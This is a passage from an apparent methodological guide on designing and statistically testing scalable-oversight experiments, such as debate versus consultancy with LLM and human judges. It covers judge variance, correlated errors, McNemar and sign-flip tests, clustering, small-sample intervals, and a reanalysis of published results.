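In an oversight experiment, the team would apply this to the difference between protocols. Suppose the pilot gives the variances used above, and the effect also varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each design below uses 400 verdicts per protocol.

| Items | Judges | Wordings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 5.9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 6.2 points |
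| 100 | 4 | 1 | 4.8 points |
| 50 | 8 | 1 | 5.5 points |
| 400, divided among the judges | 4 | 1 | 4.0 points |

The last design is the most precise because it has both many items and several judges, but it needs four times as many transcripts as the designs with 100 items. If transcripts are expensive, having four judges read the same 100 is a reasonable compromise.

### Which sources dominated in practice

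Messing applied this method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 responses from four chatbots and a panel of three LLM judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, judges' reactions to particular items for 16.7%, and their reactions to particular wordings for 12.4%. Together, these three parts made up 73% of the variance, and between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% but required nine times as many judge calls. The largest design, with five wordings and eight repeats, required 120 times as many and reduced the error by only another 5%.

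On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance. The main source of error therefore depends on the kind of test.

Much of the 43.8% reflects how strict each judge is. A strict judge lowers the score under both protocols in an oversight experiment, so this effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and only the judge-by-protocol part remains. A team that used Messing's percentages to plan its own experiment would therefore use too many judges.

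The finding about wording is also less general than it looks. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) found that, on another safety benchmark, changing a single judge model's prompt moved the rate of responses marked harmful by up to 24.2 points. With the prompts spread over three judge models, the maximum was 25.0. Messing allowed only rewordings that kept the same rubric and answer format, while Zhang's prompts included both atomic and holistic versions, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

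### What more items can buy

*Ask Which, Not How Good* concerns benchmarks that compare AI systems, but the mathematics carries over if one reads "protocol" for "system". Nine judges scored 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. Reliability here means the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between systems. With a single judge and unlimited items, it approaches

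system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

and can go no higher. On MT-Bench with its original instructions, two judges and 30 items were as reliable as one judge and 77 items when the target was 0.75. When the target was 0.80, no number of items was enough for one judge, because the limit was 0.798. The limit also depends on which judges one admits. With a generic scoring rubric, it was 0.600 for all nine judges, which included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, and 0.798 for the six current models.

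The limit rose to 0.986 when four judges chose between two responses instead of giving scores, and one judge was enough to rank the systems reliably. This is weak evidence that small panels are enough for oversight experiments, even though oversight judges also choose between two answers, because the high figure reflects how different the systems were, with win rates between 10% and 87%. The system-by-judge variance was 0.0011, so the gap between two systems' win rates still varied from judge to judge with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. That variation is small compared with the gap between a very good system and a very bad one, but almost as large as a protocol effect of 5 points.

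The paper's own thresholds lead to the same conclusion. With one judge, a difference between two systems had to reach 19.1 points to be significant with 30 items, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805. The last 305 items bought almost nothing, while a second judge lowered the threshold at 805 items to 7.1 points. (A true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time.)

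The best way to divide a fixed number of calls also changes when the claim covers a class of judges. On MT-Bench, the optimum was 30 items and four judges for 120 calls, and 108 items and ten judges for 1,080 calls. Every optimal design used one verdict per judge per item. The judges need to be different models, because running the same model through a second provider produced at most 5% of the disagreement found between distinct models.

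### When judges agree because they share errors

A natural check on a result from one judge is to repeat the experiment with a judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026) tested this check in a preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Five judge models from three providers reassessed 4,000 pairs of responses from nine chatbot systems. People had already voted on the same pairs. Each judge's verdicts implied a ranking of the systems. The rank correlation with the human ranking, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The median was 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8 that Han and Kim had set in advance for a stable ranking.

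They then looked at 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes showed a significant preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reached the same conclusion as the humans on 22 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so requiring them to agree removed no errors. Two judges that agree may therefore share a mistake, but a second judge can still expose a bad one. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only 7 of them. Requiring agreement with Luna removed most of its errors but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs.

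The study has weaknesses. Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, though for a logistical reason. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain why it did poorly. The human votes also measure preference rather than truth, so the shared "mistake" might be a quirk of the voters.

Shared errors make a panel worth fewer judges than it contains. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ across items, J judges provide as much information about those items as

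J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table gives the results of two studies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses.

| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
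| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

As the number of judges J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with Kohli's correlation could be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent judges. Kohli's nine models reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, and the best of them reached 71.8% alone. Choosing models from different companies did not help much either. Among Hossain and colleagues' frontier models, errors correlated at 0.42 between providers and at 0.40 within Google's Gemini family, compared with 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one.

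Repeated samples from one model are even less independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between such samples. Taking the majority of five votes raised their smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A team that ignores these correlations will be overconfident. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 response pairs, each with ten votes. Counting each pair once gave a significant result in 52% of the draws, and treating the 1,000 votes as independent raised that to 79%.

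The effective number measures how far extra judges average out errors on the same items. It is not the J in the judge-by-protocol term, because some of those errors cancel when the team subtracts one protocol's score from the other's. Ten judges that get the same hard questions wrong may still differ in how much debate helps them, in which case they count as ten for that term. They count as fewer only if related models also respond similarly to debate. For example, with two models from each of three companies and a correlation of 0.5 between the effects of debate on models from the same company, the six judges would count as 6/1.5, or four. No published correlation of this kind exists for debate, so a team would have to estimate it from its own panel.

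### Human judges

With people, the same problem arises because each person usually judges several items. Verdicts from one person resemble each other, since some people are better judges than others. If each person gives m verdicts, and two verdicts from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of average accuracy is larger than for independent verdicts by a factor called the design effect:

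1 + (m − 1)ρ

At ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.4 for nine verdicts per person and 3.3 for 47, the number of test questions that Khan and colleagues gave each judge. At 3.3, a thousand verdicts provide about as much information as 300 from different people, so even a small correlation matters when each person gives many verdicts.

Much of the variance between judges cancels when everyone judges both protocols. Suppose 20 people judge 47 items each and are right 80% of the time on average. At ρ = 0.05, the variance between people is 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008, so their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 9 points. If ten people judge only debates and the other ten only consultancies, one group may happen to be more skilled, and the standard error of the protocol effect is 4.7 points. If all 20 judge about half their items under each protocol, a skilled person raises both averages. If people's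 skill at one protocol has a correlation of 0.8 with their skill at the other, the standard error falls to 2.8 points and the design effect to about 1.2.

Judge-by-protocol variance is again the part that does not cancel, since some people are relatively better at judging debates and others at questioning a consultant. Michael and colleagues included both kinds of variation in a statistical model of their results. Their estimate for relative skill at consultancy with human experts corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points near 75% accuracy. The estimate is very rough because there were only 19 participants, but it gives no reason to assume that the variation is small.

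Some of the variation between judges may have identifiable causes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Mainstream judges switched from a correct initial judgment to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Among sceptical judges, the two protocols produced similar patterns. An experiment that recruited only one of these groups would give a misleading estimate of the effect for the public as a whole, however many people took part.

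Having each person judge both protocols also introduces learning effects. If everyone starts with consultancy, debate gets the more experienced judges. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy several months after debate, when many participants had already judged a good number of debates, so consultancy got the more experienced judges. They also revealed the correct answer after every session, whereas Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training, to minimize learning.

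A team can balance practice by having half the participants start with each protocol, or by mixing the protocols throughout. Nobody should see the same item twice, so half the group judges an item as a debate and the other half judges it as a consultancy. Balancing does not fully remove practice effects if habits transfer unevenly. Someone who has learned to press a lone consultant for quotations may judge debates better afterwards, while practice at debates may do little for consultancy. Carro and colleagues avoided this carryover by giving each participant a single debate, but they needed 507 people for about as many verdicts as 11 people would provide at 47 each. A safeguard that needs fewer people is to compare the protocols using only the items each person judged before switching, and check whether the effect is similar to the one in the full data.

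## Testing the difference between two protocols

After collecting the verdicts, the team tests whether the difference between two protocols is larger than chance would usually produce. The standard tests assume independent observations, but many verdicts in an oversight experiment are related, so the team first has to arrange its data correctly.

### One row per item

The data table should have one row for each item, like this extract from an imaginary experiment with five verdicts per transcript:

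| Item | Story | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 2 | A | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | B | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Each score is the share of correct verdicts. For consultancy, the team averages the verdicts for each assigned side and then averages the two results, so both sides count equally even if some verdicts were unreadable. The mean of the last column is the estimated protocol effect. The story column shows which items may resemble each other.

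Entering every verdict as a separate row can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose a judge is right on 82 of 100 items with debate and 70 of 100 by direct answering. The usual test for two separate samples divides the difference by its standard error, which it calculates from the average accuracy of 76%:

z = 0.12 / √(0.76 × 0.24 × 2 / 100) = 2.0

The p-value is 0.047. Suppose the judge answers every item five times and both accuracies stay the same. A team that enters 410 correct verdicts out of 500 for one protocol and 350 out of 500 for the other gets z = 4.4 and a p-value of about 0.00001, even though it has added no items. If the judge gave the same verdict on an item every time, the extra 400 rows per protocol are copies of the first 100.

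Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. If the protocols were equally good and ran on separate items, it would give a significant result 38% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, with a judge that always repeats its verdict. With the judge from the earlier pilot, whose single verdicts have a reliability of 0.63, the rate would be about 29%. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers for this reason and computes the standard error from each question's mean score. With this method, z for the pilot judge would rise from 2.0 to about 2.4, a real gain from averaging out some noise.

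### McNemar's exact test

McNemar's test compares two protocols on the same items when each item is scored right or wrong. It uses only the discordant items, which are scored right under one protocol and wrong under the other. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that this is because items with the same result under both protocols carry no information about the difference.

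Let b be the number of items the judge gets right only with debate, and c the number it gets right only by direct answering. If the protocols were equally good, each discordant item would be a fair coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. *Lost in the Request* (2026) gives the formula:

p = 2 × (sum of C(b + c, i) for i from 0 to the smaller of b and c) / 2^(b + c)

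Here C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of b + c. With 16 items favouring debate and 4 favouring direct answering, the sum is 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196. Doubling it and dividing by 2²⁰ gives 0.012.

The next table compares this result with a second experiment that has the same accuracies, 82% and 70%, but more discordant items.

| | 16 and 4 discordant | 22 and 10 discordant |
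|---|---|---|
| Right under both protocols | 66 | 60 |
| Wrong under both protocols | 14 | 8 |
| Standard error of the paired difference | 4.3 points | 5.5 points |
| p, unpaired test | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| p, McNemar's exact test | 0.012 | 0.050 |
| p, McNemar's test, chi-squared version | 0.014 | 0.052 |
| p, McNemar's test, mid-p version | 0.007 | 0.035 |

The unpaired test gives the same result for both experiments because it uses only the accuracies. The difference between the discordant counts b and c determines the size of the effect, which is 12 points in both experiments, while their sum determines the noise. Readers can't run the right test from the two accuracies alone, but they can if the paper also reports b and c.

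The counts also suggest that debate led the judge to wrong answers on some items it would otherwise have got right, 4 in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Some of these reversals will be judge noise, however, since the pilot judge changed 12 of 100 verdicts when it reread the same transcripts. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in a retest, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. The 7 discordant items split 4 to 3, for a p-value of 1.

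Several versions of the test are in use. The chi-squared version compares (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) with a standard table. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to it at 25 discordant items, and Chandrahas's library has nearly the same rule. A computer can calculate the exact version instantly at any size, so there is little reason to switch. The mid-p version is less cautious than the exact one because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. The exact test's extra caution is why it gives the second experiment a slightly higher p-value than the unpaired test does, despite the smaller standard error. The exact p-value is 0.0501, so the result is significant under the mid-p version but not under the exact one, and the team should choose a version before it sees the data.

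### Consultancy and the sign-flip permutation test

McNemar's test does not directly fit consultancy when researchers run each item twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Each item then has two judgments, so its score can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Debate has the same problem if the judge reads each transcript in both orders. The table shows 100 hypothetical items, with accuracies of 82% for debate and 70% for consultancy.

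| Consultancy score | Debate right | Debate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 10 |
| 0 | 8 | 6 |

McNemar's test requires binary scores, and different ways of making these scores binary give contradictory results. If the team drops the items with half scores, 8 discordant items favour debate and 2 favour consultancy, for a p-value of 0.11. If it rounds the half scores up, consultancy's accuracy becomes 86% and debate appears less accurate. If it treats the two assigned sides as separate rows, the split is 38 to 14 and the p-value is 0.001, but this counts every debate verdict twice.

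The sign-flip permutation test uses the differences as they are. If the protocols were interchangeable, an item with a difference of +0.5 could just as easily have had −0.5. A computer flips the sign of each item's difference at random, calculates the new mean, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these means at least as far from zero as the observed mean. For the table above, the p-value is 0.006. Chandrahas's library tries every possible pattern of signs when there are 12 or fewer items and samples patterns at random when there are more.

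With right-or-wrong scores, this is the same test as McNemar's exact test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that the two had identical error rates and power.

The test assumes that the items are independent and that, without a protocol effect, positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely. A protocol that helps a little on 90 items and hurts a lot on 10 could have an average effect of zero and still violate the second assumption. With 100 items the p-value would usually still be close to correct, so dependence between items is the more serious problem.

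### Items that come in clusters

Debate is likely to have a similar effect on all the questions about one story, so treating them as independent is pseudoreplication again, with stories in place of items. Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. A team therefore cannot tell from the format of its data how much correction it needs.

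Miller's clustered standard error for a protocol effect takes each item's difference minus the mean difference, adds these deviations within each cluster, squares the totals, and sums them:

standard error = √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²) / n

If the deviations within a story tend to have the same sign, the totals are large and the standard error grows. If they cancel out, the formula gives about the same result as the ordinary one.

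The cluster bootstrap gives a similar answer by simulation. It draws whole stories at random with replacement until it has as many as the original experiment, calculates the protocol effect, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The permutation test also has a clustered form, in which all the differences within a story change sign together. All three methods allow any pattern of dependence within a cluster but assume that the clusters are independent of each other.

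They also need enough clusters. The table shows what happens with equal-sized clusters whose mean effects are roughly normal.

| Clusters | Actual coverage of a nominal 95% bootstrap interval | Correct multiplier in place of 1.96 | Smallest possible p in a clustered sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 85% | 2.78 | 0.06 |
| 10 | about 90% | 2.26 | 0.002 |
| 20 | about 93% | 2.09 | below 0.001 |
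| 50 | about 94% | 2.01 | below 0.001 |

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. An interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors on each side has the same shortfall in coverage as the bootstrap. With five clusters, the permutation test is too conservative. There are only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and the test can't reach significance at the 5% level however large the effect.

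A simple remedy is to calculate the mean difference for each cluster and run a t-test on those means, using the larger multiplier in the table. This works when the clusters are similar in size. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) took a related approach with 25 judge models from eight companies, treating each company as a cluster because models from one company tend to behave alike. This made the standard errors 1.37 to 1.63 times as large, and two of the four main effects no longer clearly exceeded the paper's threshold for practical importance.

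### Mixed-effects logistic models

A table with one row per item is not enough when the judges are people who each see different items under different protocols. Items and judges are then both sources of dependence, and neither nests inside the other. A mixed-effects logistic model keeps every verdict as a separate row and represents the dependence explicitly:

log-odds of a correct verdict = baseline + protocol effect + item effect + judge effect + this judge's own response to the protocol

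The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The model treats item and judge effects as draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely they spread, instead of estimating each effect freely. Further terms can represent transcripts, stories or practice.

The model handles unequal numbers of verdicts and can separate the effect of a skilled judge from that of an easy item, but it makes stronger assumptions than the other methods and its results are harder to read. For example, a protocol effect of 0.67 in log-odds raises accuracy from 50% to 66%, from 70% to 82%, or from 90% to 95%, depending on the starting accuracy. To get an effect in percentage points, a team has to average the model's predictions over its items and judges.

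Leaving out the last term is a common way to get a falsely precise result. Without it, the model assumes that debate helps every judge equally, so a thousand verdicts from five judges look like strong evidence about judges in general. Including the term doesn't help much with only five judges, because the software often estimates the spread as exactly zero, which has the same effect as omitting it. The fit can also fail when almost all the verdicts are correct. Arawjo lists the difficulty of fitting such models to small samples among the reasons AI evaluations need their own statistical tools. For an experiment in which one LLM judges every item under both protocols, the sign-flip test is simpler and assumes less.

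### Which methods work with small samples

Miller's methods rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations has a roughly normal distribution. Miller considers this approximation sufficient for any test with many questions, and the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the approximation works on smaller tests. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, simulated 200 datasets for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

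With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. The problem is most obvious when the observed accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a judge gets 20 out of 20 items right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the judge could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval uses the standard error implied by each possible true accuracy instead of the observed one, and in this case it runs from 84% to 100%. Wilson intervals had good coverage at all four sizes. For 80 correct out of 100, the two methods give similar intervals, 71% to 87% for Wilson and 72% to 88% for the usual formula.

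In the simulations with clustered questions, and in those with two models answering the same questions, only Bayesian intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. These intervals combine the data with an assumed distribution of plausible accuracies. The comparison favoured them because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the distributions the Bayesian methods assumed. In further tests where the distributions didn't match, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as those based on the central limit theorem.

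Arawjo ran a wider comparison to choose the default methods for *evalstats*, a Python library for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The comparison used random subsets of real benchmark results and artificial data, which included extreme cases such as two models that disagree on many items but where the same model almost always scores higher. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the difference between two models scored right or wrong on the same items.

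| Items | Bootstrap, artificial / real data | Bonett–Price, artificial / real data | Paired Bayesian, artificial / real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.9% / 83.0% | 99.2% / 98.2% | 98.6% / 97.1% |
| 30 | 76.4% / 91.0% | 98.3% / 97.5% | 98.0% / 96.6% |
| 50 | 82.8% / 93.5% | 97.5% / 96.9% | 97.3% / 96.1% |
| 100 | 88.6% / 95.5% | 96.7% / 96.8% | 95.7% / 96.2% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The evidence for this is good at 15 or 30 items. At 100, the bootstrap missed its target on the artificial data but reached it on real results, so the extreme cases seem to account for much of the shortfall. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method, but Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price because it had better coverage in the worst cases and runs much faster, though it detected real differences slightly less often.

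The Bonett–Price interval is easy to calculate by hand. It adds one item to each discordant count and two to the total, then applies the usual formula:

p₁ = (b + 1) / (n + 2), p₂ = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

interval = p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (n + 2))

For the experiment with 16 and 4 discordant items, this gives an interval of 3.0 to 20.5 points. The interval from the central limit theorem is 3.5 to 20.5, so Miller's method works well here even with only 100 items.

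The central limit theorem and the bootstrap work much less well when there are few discordant items. Suppose debate wins on 4 items out of 100, direct answering wins on none, and the other 96 have the same result. The central limit theorem gives an interval of 0.1 to 7.9 points, which excludes zero. The bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.034, twice the 1.7% of resamples that miss all four items. But McNemar's exact p-value is 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way, and the Bonett–Price interval runs from −0.7 to 8.6. With fewer than six discordant items, the exact test can never be significant at the 5% level. *Lost in the Request* uses the exact test because the approximations are unreliable when discordant items are few. In its results on one dataset of emails, the median number of discordant items was 18, and 20 of 114 comparisons had fewer than 10.

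The exact test is somewhat too cautious. When the models in Arawjo's artificial data did not differ, the exact test gave a significant result 1.0% of the time and the mid-p version 1.9%, both well below the permitted 5%. When the models did differ, the exact test detected the difference in 28.4% of cases and the mid-p version in 33.2%. Arawjo therefore recommends mid-p for right-or-wrong scores.

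Averaging repeated verdicts removes most of these problems, because the scores then take many values. An ordinary t interval on the item differences had 95% coverage with continuous scores, even with 15 items, and at least 94% on a five-point scale. The half-point scores from consultancy probably fall between these cases and right-or-wrong scores. For averaged scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size. The sign-flip test or a t-test seems a better choice for an oversight experiment, because the protocol effect is a difference between means, and a rank test can give a result with the opposite sign when a few items have large differences.

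The following recommendations draw on all three sets of results and assume independent items.

| Items | One right-or-wrong verdict per protocol | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | Report the counts without a test | Report the scores without a test |
| 15 to 100 | McNemar's test (exact or mid-p), Bonett–Price interval | Sign-flip test, t interval |
| Several hundred | The same, or Miller's formulas if there are dozens of discordant items | Miller's formulas |

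*evalstats* does not report statistics below the minimum of 15. Bowyer and colleagues do not give a number above which the central limit theorem is safe to use, because that number depends on the data. Miller's advice conflicts with theirs less than the papers' titles suggest, since Miller recommends that new tests have at least 1,000 questions.

Arawjo also warns researchers never to run tests on raw scores from an LLM judge, because the judge's biases can look like a real difference between the systems it scores. That warning applies to judges that stand in for human raters. An oversight experiment measures the judge's own accuracy against an answer key, so no correction is necessary.

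### Correcting for several comparisons

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If a team compares two equally good protocols on nine tasks and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false positive across a set of tests at or below 5%. Suppose four tasks give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20. The team compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first value that exceeds its threshold. The first two results are significant, but the third is not, because 0.030 is above 0.025. The Bonferroni correction compares every value with 0.05/4, so only the first result would be significant. Holm's procedure gives the same protection against false positives, so there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni.

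The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and three of the four tasks would count as significant under it. It suits an exploratory search for tasks worth studying further, but is too lenient if a single positive result would support the paper's main claim.

More elaborate methods use the correlation between tests that share items. In Arawjo's simulations with right-or-wrong scores, the chance of showing that the best condition beat all the others was 21.0% with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm and 22.8% with the recommended method, Romano–Wolf. A team with three or four protocols loses very little power by using Holm instead.

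A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it does not report. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, which gives 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction over all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, even though MMLU has 14,042 questions. Per-question results were not public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. With a paired test, more of the gaps might have been significant.

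A team can limit the power it loses to correcting for multiple comparisons by naming a few main comparisons in advance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* fixed 28 tests in writing before the main data collection and labelled another 12 as exploratory. It reports Holm-adjusted results both for the 28 and for all 40. A team running an oversight experiment might name a single main comparison, such as debate against consultancy averaged over all tasks, and treat the results for each task as exploratory.

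### When one result is significant and another is not

Suppose debate adds 12 points for one judge and 7 points for another, each with a standard error of 5.5 points. The p-values are 0.03 and 0.20. If the errors are independent, the 5-point difference between the two effects has a standard error of 5.5 × √2, or 7.8 points, and a p-value of 0.52. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that the effect of debate differs between the judges, even though only the first judge's effect is significant at the 0.05 level.

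The same mistake can occur with three protocols. If debate is significantly better than direct answering and consultancy is not, debate may still be no better than consultancy. The team has to test debate against consultancy directly.

When two judges have read the same transcripts, the team can subtract one judge's difference between protocols from the other's on each item, then run the sign-flip test on the results. The subtraction cancels any variation the judges share. If the judges' errors are independent, detecting a difference between two effects takes twice as many items as detecting one effect of the same size. Small experiments therefore rarely have enough items to show which judges or tasks benefit most from debate.

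### Showing that an effect is small

To support a claim that two protocols are equally good, the team needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, it chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in practice. It then tests whether the effect is significantly above the negative margin and significantly below the positive one, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two margins. The table uses a margin of 5 points.

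| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.5 | 3.2 to 20.8 | 4.6 to 19.4 | Debate helps |
| 1 | 4.0 | −6.8 to 8.8 | −5.6 to 7.6 | Inconclusive |
| 1 | 2.0 | −2.9 to 4.9 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Any effect is smaller than 5 points |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.8 to 5.2 | 1.2 to 4.8 | Debate helps, but by less than 5 points |

The second and third experiments have the same estimate, and neither result is statistically significant, but only the third supports a claim of no important effect. Such claims need large samples. With the variances from the earlier worked example and one judgment per transcript, an experiment would need about 754 items to have 80% power to show equivalence within 5 points, even if the true effect were zero.

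*JudgeSense* shows how often small studies fall in the second row. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked whether rewording a judge's instructions changes its verdicts. For each judge and task, they measured how often the judge's verdicts agreed across two wordings, then subtracted how often they agreed when the wording stayed the same. Most tasks had 250 items. Of the 87 combinations of judge and task that were consistent enough to interpret, 36 had an estimated effect smaller than their own minimum detectable effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues call these results "uninformative rather than null".

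In earlier work with three judges from one company, they had reported that rewording had no meaningful effect on a task about factual accuracy. With 24 judges, rewording reduced agreement on that task by 5.7 points on average, well above the 2 points they regard as important. On a task about the relevance of search results, the average loss was 3.4 points, and 9 of the 24 judges had estimates within 2 points of zero. They do not call this a null result, because 13 of the 24 estimates were below what the data could reliably detect.

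However, "uninformative" is too strong a label for some of the 36 effects. An estimate is significant at about 2 standard errors but reaches the minimum detectable effect only at 2.8 standard errors. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 68 of the 87 effects were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at a 10% false discovery rate, but only 51 reached their own minimum detectable effect. At least 17 of the 36 were therefore significant. The minimum detectable effect is useful for planning an experiment, but the confidence interval is a better guide once the data are in.

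A small estimate is evidence of a small effect only if its confidence interval is also narrow. For a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash judging which of two responses people preferred, the estimated effect of rewording was exactly zero. Its 95% interval ran from −3.8 to 3.8 points, so the true effect could be larger than 2 points. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on the relevance task, the estimate was 0.8 points, with a narrower 95% interval of −0.4 to 2.2. The corresponding 90% interval is roughly −0.3 to 1.9, so this result would narrowly pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. However, Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose that margin after seeing the first judge's results, and a pass this narrow would be convincing only if the margin had been fixed in advance.

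## What published experiments with human judges can support

In four experiments with human judges, the judges were 9 to 10.5 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. A fifth comparison, with weaker debaters, found no advantage for debate. The papers report percentages rather than individual verdicts, but a reader can usually work out the counts. For example, Michael and colleagues report 74% accuracy in 96 consultancies, and 71 is the only number of correct verdicts that rounds to 74%. All the counts in the table are reconstructed this way. A session is one debate or consultancy judged by one person. The p-values come from the standard two-sample test, which treats every session as independent.

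| Experiment | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 130 of 154 | 71 of 96 | 0.043 |
| Michael and colleagues, AI experts | 68 of 87 | 61 of 76 | 0.74 |
| Khan and colleagues | about 419 of 476 | about 373 of 477 | below 0.001 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 314 of 448 | 269 of 448 | 0.002 |
| Carro and colleagues | 53 of 92 | 39 of 80 | 0.25 |

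The third row is the least certain because its counts assume that the sessions split evenly between debates and consultancies. Khan and colleagues report 161 wrong verdicts out of 953, with error rates of 12% in debates and 22% in consultancies.

### A result on the border of significance

Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04 for the difference between 84% and 74%. Both 129 and 130 correct debates round to 84%, but the true count was presumably 130, which gives p = 0.043, because 129 gives p = 0.059. One more wrong verdict would therefore have made the result non-significant. A continuity correction, a common adjustment for counts being whole numbers, would also make it non-significant by raising the p-value to 0.063.

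The 95% interval for the effect runs from about 0 to 21 points. If the true gap were 10 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about half the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 259 sessions per protocol. At such low power, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large, so this experiment alone would be a poor guide to the size of the effect. The later experiments had more sessions and also found gaps of about 10 points, which makes it less likely that this estimate is far too large.

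The same paper has firmer evidence that debates are shorter than consultancies. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds and human consultancies 4.0 (p < 0.0001). Judges could stop at any time and lost a little of their score for each extra round, so this difference is a real saving of effort. But it is not evidence about accuracy, and Michael and colleagues attribute a quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates partly to judges who stopped after a single round.

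### Sessions that share a judge, a story or a question

None of these experiments had fully independent sessions. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiment in a footnote. They asked several questions about each story, ran more than one session on some questions, and had a different mix of participants in each condition. They then made two checks.

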